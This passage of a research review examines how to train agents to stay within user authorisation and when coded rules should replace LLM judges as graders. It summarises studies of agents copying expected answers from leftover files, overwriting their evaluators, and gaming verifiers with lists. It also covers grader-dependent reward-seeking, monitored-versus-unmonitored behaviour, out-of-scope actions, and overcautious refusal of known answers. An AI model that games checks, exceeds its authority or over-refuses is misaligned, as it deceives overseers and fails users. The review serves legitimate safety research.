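Suppose a developer trains an agent with a restraint criterion, and over-action becomes rare on the training tasks. One explanation, the authorisation hypothesis, is that the policy has learned to compare its actions with what the user authorised. The other, the checklist hypothesis, is that it has learned to avoid the particular over-actions that the grader checks, in situations that resemble the training tasks. Both kinds of policy earn the same reward in training, so the reward curve cannot distinguish them. Their behaviour should differ on new tasks:

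| Test | Authorisation hypothesis | Checklist hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of over-action that the grader never penalised | Becomes rarer | Stays about as common |
| A task where the user authorises an action that the grader used to penalise | The policy does it | The policy still avoids it |
| A prompt without cues that were always present in training | The policy holds back wherever it can work out the scope from the rest of the task | Restraint weakens if the policy had tied it to the cues |

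No single test is enough. A policy that had become overly cautious on every task would do well on unseen over-actions, and only the authorised tasks would reveal the problem. Removing cues is the hardest test to interpret, because a sentence that states the scope is both a cue and information the agent needs. Without that sentence, even an agent that fully respects authorisation can overstep.

Direct evidence would come from a study that trains a policy to avoid over-action and then runs at least one of these tests. Most of the evidence is indirect. It shows how verdicts generalise on other tasks, how untrained agents behave, or how well judges recognise over-action.

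### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

The most detailed study of how a grader's verdicts carry over to new cases offers only indirect evidence, because it uses trivia questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore scored higher on average than "I don't know" only when the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

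The 814 runs covered many graders, including an answer key, LLM judges without reference answers, and artificial graders with planted errors. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 new ones for testing.

At its normal threshold, a judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. In the strictest setting, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted an answer only if it gave the answer a probability above 0.98 of being correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

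Seventeen of the training questions were about the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of these correctly before training, and the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other questions about former-state capitals that it could answer before training, but to only 1% of the questions about present-day capitals.

To test whether so few verdicts could have caused this, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. The table shows the share of unseen former-state capitals that the model had known and then refused to give. The lenient grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and the strict one accepted about 35%.

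| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama, lenient grader | Llama, strict grader | Qwen, strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | not tested | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | not tested | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 90% | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is an average of two or three runs, but the effect is far larger than the differences between runs. With the lenient grader, refusal rates ended at 0%, 1% and 13% in the three runs where it accepted all twelve answers, and at 79%, 93% and 100% in the three where it rejected them. Strictness explains some of the loss in the strict columns, where Llama refused 31% of the capitals even when the grader rejected none of the twelve, but it cannot explain the difference in the lenient column.

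A developer who tracked only the overall abstention rate would have missed all of this. The models trained with the lenient grader said "I don't know" to 8% of ordinary test questions when the grader accepted the twelve answers, and to 6% when it rejected them.

Verdicts about single answers had hardly any effect on how the model answered other questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model tended to memorise it for that question alone. Yue and Vance measured how far an effect carried over by dividing its size on new questions by its size on training questions. The ratio was 0.09 for wrong answers that one judge rewarded and others did not. It was between 0.77 and 0.87 when the grader concentrated its rejections on kinds of question the model could recognise, and about 0.04 when the grader rejected a random half of each kind. A preference for long answers also carried over well,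 with a ratio of 0.67, because a model can make any answer long.

The models also learned a more absolute version of a judge's pattern of rejections. One judge, OLMo-2, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training on these verdicts, Llama refused to give 89% of the former-state capitals and 5% of the present-day ones. At the strict setting, Llama refused to give most of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

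A jury of five judges did not help. It accepted an answer if at least three of them did, with thresholds that made it as strict as the single judges. The jury rejected 11 of Qwen's 12 answers and 10 of Llama's, and after training the models refused 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals, respectively. Most of the judges rejected answers to the same kind of question. A more lenient jury rejected only two of Qwen's answers and four of Llama's, but Yue and Vance did not train any models with it.

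Training taught the models to refuse questions about capitals they could still name. When the researchers prevented Llama from producing the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

### From kinds of question to kinds of action

If agents learn in the same way, penalising one deletion in one task will teach a policy little about other tasks, but penalising a recognisable kind of action could affect the whole kind. One benefit is that a grader would not have to see every possible over-action, because a few penalties might cover a category, but only if they were consistent. In the trivia experiments, rejecting 80% of the correct answers to one kind of question raised refusals of new questions of that kind by 39 percentage points, while rejecting 50% raised them by only 10.

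The policy may learn to avoid a broader kind of action than the grader was meant to penalise. Suppose that every training task involving a deletion penalises the agent for deleting too much. The presence of a deletion then predicts the penalty about as well as the lack of authorisation does, and the policy may learn to avoid deletions in general. If half of the tasks instead authorise a deletion and reward the agent for carrying it out, only the user's request predicts the penalty. The mixture of tasks may therefore matter more than the wording of the restraint criterion. This is an inference from results on trivia questions, but models can evidently pick up distinctions of this sort, since Llama learned to treat former and present-day states differently although the questions had the same wording.

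The model may also learn a boundary the developer did not intend. In an earlier test by Yue and Vance, models trained with the strict Qwen judge also refused to name the capitals of little-known present-day places, withholding 61% to 80% of those they knew. The researchers had called the category "former states", but the models had learned something closer to "places that are not familiar countries". Likewise, an agent penalised for deleting users' files might become reluctant to delete any file it did not create.

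The recovered capitals suggest that a penalty may suppress an action without removing the model's ability or tendency to take it. The model could then do too much again in situations where it no longer predicts the penalty.

Factual abstention is still an imperfect stand-in for restraint. The same command can be an over-action for one user and the whole task for another, while a factual answer such as "Rome" is correct whoever asks. Answering a trivia question is also a single step that the model either takes or avoids, but an agent can do the authorised part of a job and leave the rest, so it has better options than refusing. Finally, the lost category came from a judge that wrongly rejected good answers. A restraint criterion may penalise only actions that deserve it, in which case the harm would come only from the policy generalising the penalty too widely.

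The reward for doing nothing is more similar than it looks, since an idle agent that reported honestly also earned 0.5 under the file-deletion rubric described earlier. But an agent's chance of success changes as it works, so it can't compare this reward with a single probability of being right.

Yue and Vance tried to extend the work beyond trivia. They had two judges score answers to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories. The judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in particular categories, so the task could not test the effect and the researchers trained no model on it. Their main results also come from models that a strong penalty kept close to their starting point. Without that penalty, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed, so the finding that models lost willingness but kept their knowledge may not hold when training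 is less constrained.

### Agents trained with coded checks

The direct evidence comes from experiments in which a program, not an LLM judge, detected when agents did too much. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) describes tasks in which breaking a rule earns more than any honest solution. In one family of tasks, an agent completes computing jobs and may call an external service up to an authorised limit. Extra calls finish more work, so a reward for finished work encourages the agent to exceed the limit. After 128 updates, a policy trained on this reward alone broke the rule profitably in 97.9% of attempts at one task, although only a quarter of its training tasks rewarded such violations.

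Shen then subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the record of a run contained a violation. The resulting policy did well on two of the three tests: it adapted to wider limits when the user authorised more, and it followed kinds of rules that its training had not covered. Shen gave a policy that had learned restraint about resources 32 new tasks in which the evidence and approvals needed for a release changed along the way. The policy completed 89.1% safely, compared with 53.1% for a policy trained without the penalty, and both did all the required work.

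This is the best available support for the authorisation hypothesis, but it has limits. Training without the penalty can teach violations, so part of the gap may come from the comparison policy getting worse. The instructions always stated the rules, in both training and testing, so the policy may have learned to follow stated rules, which is useful but easier than working out what a user would want. Shen also used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a program that had the exact boundary built in.

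Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained the same model to use no more authority than a task needs. A program rated every action from 0 to 1 on six scales:

- changing data
- running code
- reaching outside the environment
- reading secrets
- affecting many things at once
- leaving lasting effects

Each task had its own limits on the same scales. If z is the highest rating that a run reached on one scale and z_req is the task's limit, the excess on that scale is

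$$\max(z - z_{\text{req}},\ 0)$$

The training tasks included the same type of action in both authorised and unauthorised forms. For example, the grader penalised an agent for writing to a file when it only had to read a bug report and suggest a patch, but did not penalise an agent for the database write needed to copy a record.

Tu and Tu tested the policy on 200 tasks from families absent from training. It completed all 1,020 runs safely, compared with 689 before training. The untrained model made 79 attempts to use planted lures and 52 forbidden reads, while the trained policy made none.

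The policy learned less restraint than the headline figures suggest. A run counts as safe only if it also succeeds. Over the full set of 500 test tasks, the trained policy had 988 more safe runs than the untrained model, out of 2,896. Only 109 of these came from successful runs that no longer exceeded their authority, and the other 879 came from completing tasks that the model used to fail. The researchers also chose the best of three training runs using 206 of the 500 test tasks. On those 206 tasks, the chosen training run reached 97.6% safe success, compared with about 86% for the other two and 61.7% for the untrained model.

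The 200 tasks also tested new task families more than new kinds of over-action, because the six scales stayed the same. A policy that had learned to keep all six ratings low unless the task required otherwise would do well on these tasks. That may be a good form of restraint, but the results do not show how such a policy would treat a harm that none of the scales measures.

Zhu and colleagues found similar transfer for code edits. Supervised training, which has a model imitate good repairs, worked mainly on the types of bug it had covered. A model trained with reinforcement learning did better on new types, fixing 78.2% of the programs and rewriting little beyond the necessary change. But every test called for a small repair, so a model that had learned to always change as little as possible would score just as well, but would be a poor choice for a user who wants a file restructured.

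*RLVP* (2026) provides some evidence that penalties don't simply make a model timid. It rewarded agents for the outcome and penalised them for breaking procedural rules, such as a requirement to read a record before changing it. Violations fell almost to zero, while the agents stayed active and kept solving the tasks. However, these were new examples of familiar tasks with the same rules, so the result fits either hypothesis.

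### When nobody states the scope

The direct studies do not show how restrained a model stays when the prompt no longer states the limits. Qu and colleagues tested the effect of removing stated limits on agents that had received no special training against over-action. They wrote 76 pairs of requests that were identical except that one included a block headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the user authorised. They used rules written in advance to decide whether the agent had overstepped. Without the block, the overeager rate of Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when running GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% when running Sonnet 4.6.

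This evidence is indirect, because it shows that the agents depended on the statement but not what in their training caused this. They may have learned to look for text that resembles a list of permissions, or they may have respected authorisation all along and lost the information they needed. The effect also depended on which requests were used. In a larger set that also varied the wording, the files and three other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6.

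The software around the model mattered even more than the statement. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues. A team comparing a policy before and after training has to use the same software both times, or it may mistake the effect of the permission system for restraint in the model.

Missing information affects judges too. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the LLMs that approve or block actions in three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code). These checkers aren't used for training, so this evidence is also indirect, but they make the same decision that a restraint criterion would require. They approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared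 neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files for certain tickets but didn't mention that other people's files were off limits.

The published error rates give a rough estimate of how well these checkers would work as rewards. The table uses J from earlier, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

| Checker | J, original request | J, scope stated |
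|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Codex | −0.03 | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Qwen Code | −0.11 | 0.78 |

The samples are small, and the values in the middle column are not reliably different from zero. Stronger models did not consistently help. For Claude Code, the stronger model appeared to miss far fewer out-of-scope actions, but only because it refused to give a verdict and the software treats every refusal as a block.

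When Yang and colleagues repeated the tasks with explicit rules about scope, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The agents could already respect limits that were stated, so much of their apparent recklessness came from requests that left the limits out.

If a grader enforces rules that neither the request nor the environment reveals, the policy cannot learn to respect authorisation on those tasks. It can only guess what the grader usually forbids, which is the behaviour the checklist hypothesis predicts. A restraint criterion should therefore penalise only actions that a careful reader of the task could recognise as out of scope.

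Even when the scope is clear, a judge has to find the over-action in a long record. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two complete agent runs. In some of the worse runs, the agent makes unnecessary tool calls or makes progress on a harmful request before refusing it. All three families of judges struggled, and their accuracy fell sharply on long runs. The benchmark does not involve training a policy, so this is only indirect evidence about learning. But if a judge misses over-actions mainly in long runs, its penalties will be least consistent there, and the policy may learn restraint only on short tasks.

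### Restraint that depends on a grader

A policy could pass the tests with unseen over-actions and authorised tasks by learning to predict what graders punish, without having any aim of staying within its authorisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. It defines the term as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. By this definition, a model can collect a high reward without being a reward-seeker.

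Ordinary training cannot separate a model that seeks reward from one that does what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both behave the same way and earn the same reward. More varied training tasks may not help, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's verdicts does well on those too.

To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The conflict between grader and leaders matters because a well-meaning model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Writing the preferences into the prompt would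 be easier, but capable models may recognise that as a test.

The two models were checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Both then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
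| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint looked honest or dishonest depending on what it believed about the grader. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained on reward hacking. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the trained version.

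This evidence about over-action is indirect, because the experiments tested promises and coding style. The o3 checkpoints also came from before safety training, so the released model may behave differently. But keeping a promise is a lot like staying within a user's limits when either means doing worse on the task. A reward-seeking agent would avoid over-actions that it expected a grader to penalise, even if no grader had penalised them before. It would also carry out authorised actions if it expected the grader to reward them. Its restraint could disappear if it believed that nobody was grading, or that the grader rewarded only finished work.

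The test with missing cues therefore needs two versions. One removes the statement of scope to test whether the policy can work out what the user wants. The other removes signs of grading or monitoring to test whether the policy still acts on what the user wants. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) suggests that the second version matters even when the reward is correct. It trained agents only in monitored episodes where following the rules earned the most reward, and reinforcement learning could still amplify a difference in behaviour between monitored and unmonitored settings.

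### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained an agent on an LLM judge's verdicts about over-action and then tested it on kinds of over-action that the judge had never penalised. Shen's experiment comes closest, but a program supplied the penalties. An LLM judge could give different results, because its mistakes may follow patterns that the policy learns along with the intended behaviour.

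An experiment could use five kinds of over-action that a program can detect afterwards, such as deleting extra files, changing unrelated settings, reading passwords, contacting outside services and overspending a budget. The judge would penalise three of them in training. The other two would be possible only in the final test, because a policy that could do them in training without a penalty might learn that they were allowed.

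Each task would have two versions that differ only in what the user authorises. One group of policies would train only on the version that forbids the extra action, and another on an even mixture of both. If agents learn as the trivia models did, the first group should avoid penalised actions even when the user asks for them, and the second should follow the request. If the two groups behave alike, the mixture of tasks matters less than the trivia results suggest.

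Three comparisons would help explain the results. Policies trained on the same tasks without any restraint criterion would show how much the task reward teaches a policy to do too much. Policies penalised by a program instead of a judge would show which effects come from the judge's mistakes. Policies penalised at random, at the same overall rate, would show how much of the restraint is a general reluctance to act, since Yue and Vance found that random rejections alone made Llama lose half of its former-state capitals when the grader was strict.

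After training, the researchers would test each policy on the two unseen kinds of over-action, on tasks that authorise the penalised actions, and on prompts without the usual cues. In the prompts without cues, they should replace the scope statement with indirect information, such as a file's owner or a note in the project's documentation, so that a careful agent could still find the limit. They should separately remove any sign that someone is grading the run. A program would count the over-actions, and the results should list the authorised actions the agent failed to take alongside the over-actions it avoided.

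The most informative addition would be to repeat the test with the twelve verdicts. The researchers could take the judge's verdicts on a fixed set of runs, change only those for a dozen authorised deletions from "acceptable" to "too much", and train an agent on each version. If the agent trained on the changed verdicts made far fewer authorised deletions on new tasks, that would show that a few unfair penalties can make an agent avoid a whole kind of action. Each version would need several random seeds, because the seed alone can determine whether a training run collapses.

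## When should a deterministic rule replace the judge?

In the experiment proposed above, an LLM judge supplies the penalties and a program counts the over-actions afterwards. That program could also supply the penalties, and then the policy would have no judge to fool. Replacing a judge with a rule makes sense if code can read the graded property from a record, the policy cannot tamper with the record or the code, honest work is the easiest way to pass, and the rule usually accepts good outputs. If any of these conditions fails, a rule can train a policy as badly as a weak judge does.

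A written rule does not replace the judge if an LLM still applies it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential OpenAI method for teaching models when and how to refuse. The method breaks a safety policy into short propositions, such as that a response judges the user for asking. A grader LLM answers yes or no to each proposition, and its probabilities feed into the reward. The method reached an F1 score (a combined measure of the two kinds of error) of 97.1 on safety behaviour, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. But it still relies on a model to do the grading, and Mu and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered a lot, so it has the same weakness as any other LLM judge.

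### Code has to be able to read the property

The agent that had to delete one outdated file leaves a very good record, because a program can list every file in the folder before and after the run. For each path p, let h(p) be a fingerprint of the file's contents, and let f be the outdated file. The criterion "nothing else changed" is met if

$$\{(p, h_{\text{before}}(p)) : p \neq f\} = \{(p, h_{\text{after}}(p)) : p \neq f\}$$

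An extra deletion removes a pair from the right-hand side, an edit changes a fingerprint, and a new file adds a pair. The same lists can be used to check "file deleted", since f should appear only in the first one. These two criteria account for 7 of the rubric's 10 points, and neither needs a judge.

The comparison covers only the folder, though, so it misses deletions elsewhere on the machine. It also misses an agent that reads a password file without changing anything. Comparing the whole machine would catch more deletions, but it would also flag logs and caches that the system changes on its own. The developer would then have to list places to ignore, and the agent could change anything in them without a penalty.

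Code can check only part of the "report accurate" criterion. If the agent must end its report with a list of the files it deleted, a program can compare that list with the files actually deleted, but it cannot determine whether "I only removed clutter" is a fair description of deleting someone's notes. A policy rewarded for the list alone could put a correct list under a misleading summary, so a judge still has to grade the prose.

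### The agent must not be able to reach the record or the checker

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that reviewed contracts in a workspace that still held the results of earlier evaluations. The agents listed the directory, opened the result files and copied the expected answer word for word. They passed all 47 cases, compared with 68.1% in a clean workspace without tools. One case exposed the cheating because it mistakenly required the agent to flag a full stop as a serious violation, which no honest agent would have done. Wahi's team now plants such cases on purpose.

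Letting a policy change its checker is worse than letting it read the answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. In another study, 13 frontier models exploited script-based graders in between 0% and 22.3% of tasks, depending on the model. Closing the loopholes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success unchanged, so ordinary security work can address much of this problem.

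For the folder comparison, the program should take both lists from outside the agent's environment and store the first one where the agent cannot write. It should also wait until every process the agent started has stopped, or a background process could delete more files after the check.

### Honest work has to be the easiest way to pass

A rule can use accurate data and still test the wrong property. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that describe a set of trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model had to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applied the model's answer to the same trains and accepted it if the resulting labels were correct, so a list of the eastbound trains would also pass, even though it contains no general rule.

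On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3% and passed with some form of list on 74%. GPT-5 sometimes hid the list inside the syntax of a rule by naming individual cars. Across all the models, there were 40 of these shortcuts on the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 on the harder half. Whether doing the task honestly is the easiest way to pass therefore depends on the policy's ability as well as on the checker. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that their policies exploited LLM judges only on hard problems.

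Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps. One copy trained on the original checker. From about step 250, its reward kept rising while its success at finding real rules levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The other copy trained on a checker that renamed every train and car before applying the answer, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. This copy showed almost no gap. These are only two runs on one kind of puzzle, but they show that a bad rule can sometimes be fixed with a better rule instead of a judge.

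Unit tests have a similar weakness because they cover only some of a program's possible inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that kept revising wrong patches until one passed the tests. It succeeded on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Having a language model write new tests is not a reliable fix, since 61.9% of such tests in the same study were defective and rejected the correct patch. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns about checkers that run only the tests the model can see, or that accept printed output as evidence that the code works. It recommends attacking the checker with bad outputs before training starts.

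*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* showed that not every hole in a test suite ruins training. Gupta and Joshi add that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests in that study, a modest amount of work, removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

The proof checker Lean can verify that a mathematical proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. If a mistake makes the statement trivially true, a trivial proof earns the full reward.

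The folder comparison does well on this condition because the easiest way to keep the other files unchanged is not to touch them, which is what the user wants. But an agent that does nothing also passes, so a rule that checks for restraint always needs a separate check that the agent did the job.

### Good outputs have to get through

Rules for mathematics mostly fail in the other direction, by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. They took GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth, after finding that these agreed closely with human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93). Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it was at least 0.99 for every checker on every mathematics dataset. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and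 it was much lower:

| Checker | Recall, mathematics (average of four datasets) | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.93 | 0.47 |

In a typical false rejection, the checker rejected an angle of 45° because the answer key had π/4. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A checker that works well today may therefore work less well on the next model.

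The damage is greatest on hard problems. Suppose the policy solves a problem once in eight attempts, and the training method samples eight outputs. With a recall of r and independent attempts, the chance that at least one correct answer earns a reward is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{r}{8}\right)^8$$

This is 66% for a perfect checker, 63% at a recall of 0.93 and 38% at 0.47. At the lowest recall, the policy therefore learns from far fewer of the problems it most needs to practise. The real loss may be larger, because false rejections tend to cluster. If the answer is a formula the checker cannot parse, it may reject all eight attempts even when they are right.

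Some of this loss is easy to avoid. An audit that Gupta and Joshi cite tested four configurations of common checkers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the answers, and spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. In a different experiment, correcting a rule's false rejections during training raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

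Huang and colleagues also compared using a rule alone with having a model recheck the answers the rule rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on general science questions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond. The score was 36.4% before training and 41.4% after training with a rule that missed more than half of the correct answers. It rose to 45.0% when a good verifier model rechecked the rejected answers. With a verifier that the policy learned to fool, it ended at 35.9%, slightly below the starting score. So a rule with poor recall wastes some of the training, but using it alone may still be better than adding a model that the policy can exploit.

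If a team does need a model, its type matters. Huang and colleagues found that verifiers that write out their reasoning were much easier to fool than xVerify, which outputs its verdict directly. When they trained a policy with xVerify as the second checker, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training.

### Which restraint criteria reduce to rules?

A written limit is usually easy to check with code if the environment logs the agent's actions. Limits that depend on what the user meant are harder to check this way.

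| Restraint criterion | What code can compare | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Change files only in permitted folders | Changed paths with the permitted ones | Whether a change inside the folder was excessive |
| Contact only permitted recipients | Addresses in the message log with the permitted ones | Whether the message revealed too much |
| Stay within a spending limit | Total payments with the limit | Whether a purchase was necessary |
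| Take no step that the user didn't ask for | Nothing, unless someone has listed the permitted steps | Whether the request implied the step |

Suppose a user asks an agent to get a program running, and the agent installs a missing library. Most people would say the request implied this. Upgrading every other library on the machine is harder to defend, although both use the same command. A list of permitted commands can't separate the two cases in general, because whether an installation or upgrade is justified depends on what the program needed and what else runs on that machine.

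A fixed rule still requires judgement about scope, but that judgement is made before training starts. Whoever writes the task decides which folders are permitted, and a colleague can review that decision. An LLM judge makes a similar decision for every output, while the policy is being rewarded for outputs that change the judge's decision.

Even a simple rule that forbids an action can be hard to program correctly. Braintrust's *Behavior scoring vs output scoring for coding agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code had to fix bugs and could find the relevant code only with a special search tool, not with ordinary search commands such as grep. The first version of the checker looked for the names of these commands anywhere in what the agent typed. It flagged nine runs, seven of them wrongly. In five of those seven, the agent had only used grep to filter the output of its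 own tests.

An LLM judge agreed with the faulty checker 93% of the time and made the same mistake in five of the seven runs, so their agreement made the checker look correct. Reading the runs revealed the error. The two graders agreed on 89 of 90 runs after both were corrected and borderline cases were listed in writing. In the remaining run, the judge overlooked one forbidden command among three permitted ones, while the checker tested each command separately.

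Braintrust did not train a model on either grader. If it had used the first checker as a reward, the policy would probably have learned to stop filtering its test output, even though filtering is a useful habit. A rule repeats its mistakes as reliably as its correct verdicts, and a policy can learn from such systematic errors.

The author also had to decide what counts as a violation. In some runs, the software blocked forbidden commands before they ran. The judge at first counted these attempts as violations, which gave a compliance rate of 53%, whereas the program counted only executed actions and gave 100%. Either definition is defensible, but a team has to choose one before writing the rule.

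### Why one team let code overrule its judge

Wahi's paper argues most directly for giving rules priority. It covers several months of work on systems that improve themselves by rewriting prompts. One model proposes changes to another's instructions, a judge helps score the results, and the system keeps the changes that score best. Like reinforcement learning, this process searches for whatever the judge rewards, but it does not change any model's parameters, so the paper's evidence about reinforcement learning is only indirect.

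The judge was often too lenient with code that looked tidy. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that leaked memory and would eventually crash, while a human expert gave it 1. It praised another program's error handling as defensive, although the program silently discarded every error and contained real passwords. In contract review, the judge failed an agent that had flagged an illegal 36-month term because the agent had not also flagged a stray semicolon. It also rejected sound explanations that lacked a particular phrase. The optimiser filled the agent's explanations with the favoured vocabulary, which raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% but made the agent no better at finding problems.

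Wahi's team tried to improve the code-quality judge by changing its prompt. The table shows how often the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores for 54 code directories.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Cap on scores for memory leaks in back-end code | 25 | 0.69 |
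| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Cap on scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, score last | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewording a rubric achieves little, and that constraints the judge cannot ignore work better. The table is consistent with this view but supports it only weakly, because the last round produced only three more matches than the original rubric, each round ran once, and a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories.

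The argument for putting rules first does not depend on those numbers. In the team's current system, code checks each proposed change before an LLM auditor sees it, and the auditor cannot approve a change that the code has rejected. The code looks for problems such as too many edits, instructions to read files, and a broken output format. The auditor reads text that another model wrote to win its approval, which is close to the worst situation for an LLM judge, but the wording of a proposal cannot change how a program counts the edits. The code also uses almost no compute, while the auditor uses about ten thousand tokens and a full evaluation uses tens of millions.

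The rejections support a more limited role for both the code checks and the model auditor. Over about 50 rounds, the system blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both checks, and the system reversed them only because performance then fell, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Checking a proposed change with code or a model does not show how well it will work. Two more changes were rejected because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples per change and the code allowed only one.

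Some of the worst failures in the paper came from code. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies lacked the expected scores, so the software filled in a 3 for each one. Because the reference scores were mostly close to 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty rubric as the best. Elsewhere, an error in loading the human labels marked some illegal contracts as acceptable, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the agent's instructions to match those labels.

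Wahi makes a rule's rejections final, while Huang and colleagues make its acceptances final and have a model recheck the rejections. Each choice suits the rule it was made for. A mathematics checker is almost always right when it accepts an answer, but many of its rejections are wrong. With well-written unit tests, a failure usually means the program is broken, but a pass may only mean that the tests checked too little. A team should therefore find out which of its rule's verdicts is reliable before deciding how to combine the rule with a judge.

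### Training on tests and training on an LLM's verdicts

There is little direct evidence on how the choice between a rule and a judge affects agents, but work from OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project on training data, comes close. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on eight sources of tasks with identical settings. In one source, an LLM verified the agent's work on freelance jobs. The table compares that source with three that use tests.

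| Task source and grader | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks (%) | Average of three benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (Before reinforcement learning) | 23.7 | 15.1 |
| Short Python functions, unit tests | 35.7 | 21.7 |
| R2E-Gym, tests from real projects | 28.7 | 17.4 |
| Freelance jobs, LLM verifier | 22.3 | 15.3 |
| SWE-smith, tests from real projects | 24.3 | 15.1 |

The best source with tests beat the one with the LLM verifier by 6.4 points on average, well above the difference of about 2 points between repeated runs. But SWE-smith also uses tests and did no better than the source with the LLM verifier. The sources also differ in their tasks, and short Python functions may be better practice for these benchmarks than freelance jobs.

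The two main runs also differed during training. With the LLM verifier, the reward rose smoothly from 0.54 to 0.73, and the agent learned to write 42% less reasoning and make 59% fewer self-corrections. Its score on a finance benchmark rose from 17.3% to 22.4%, but it hardly improved on the three benchmarks in the table. With unit tests on the Python functions, the reward rose only from 0.47 to 0.51, and the agent learned to explore more. The reward then collapsed to 0.14, as the agent kept thinking until it ran out of time. The scores in the table come from a version saved before the collapse. Reliable verdicts evidently do not guarantee stable training, and the run whose reward rose more smoothly was the less useful one.

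A fair comparison would keep the tasks the same and change only the grader. Ackermann and colleagues did this for school arithmetic, and the rule trained better policies than the judge, even when the judge had their best safeguard. For code, Plesner and colleagues replaced unit tests with LLM judges. The smaller judge accepted slightly more of the correct programs than the larger one, but it also accepted more wrong ones and trained a worse policy. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on long agent tasks.

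### Matching the grader to the task

Most agent tasks have several of the properties in this table, so different criteria in one rubric may need different graders.

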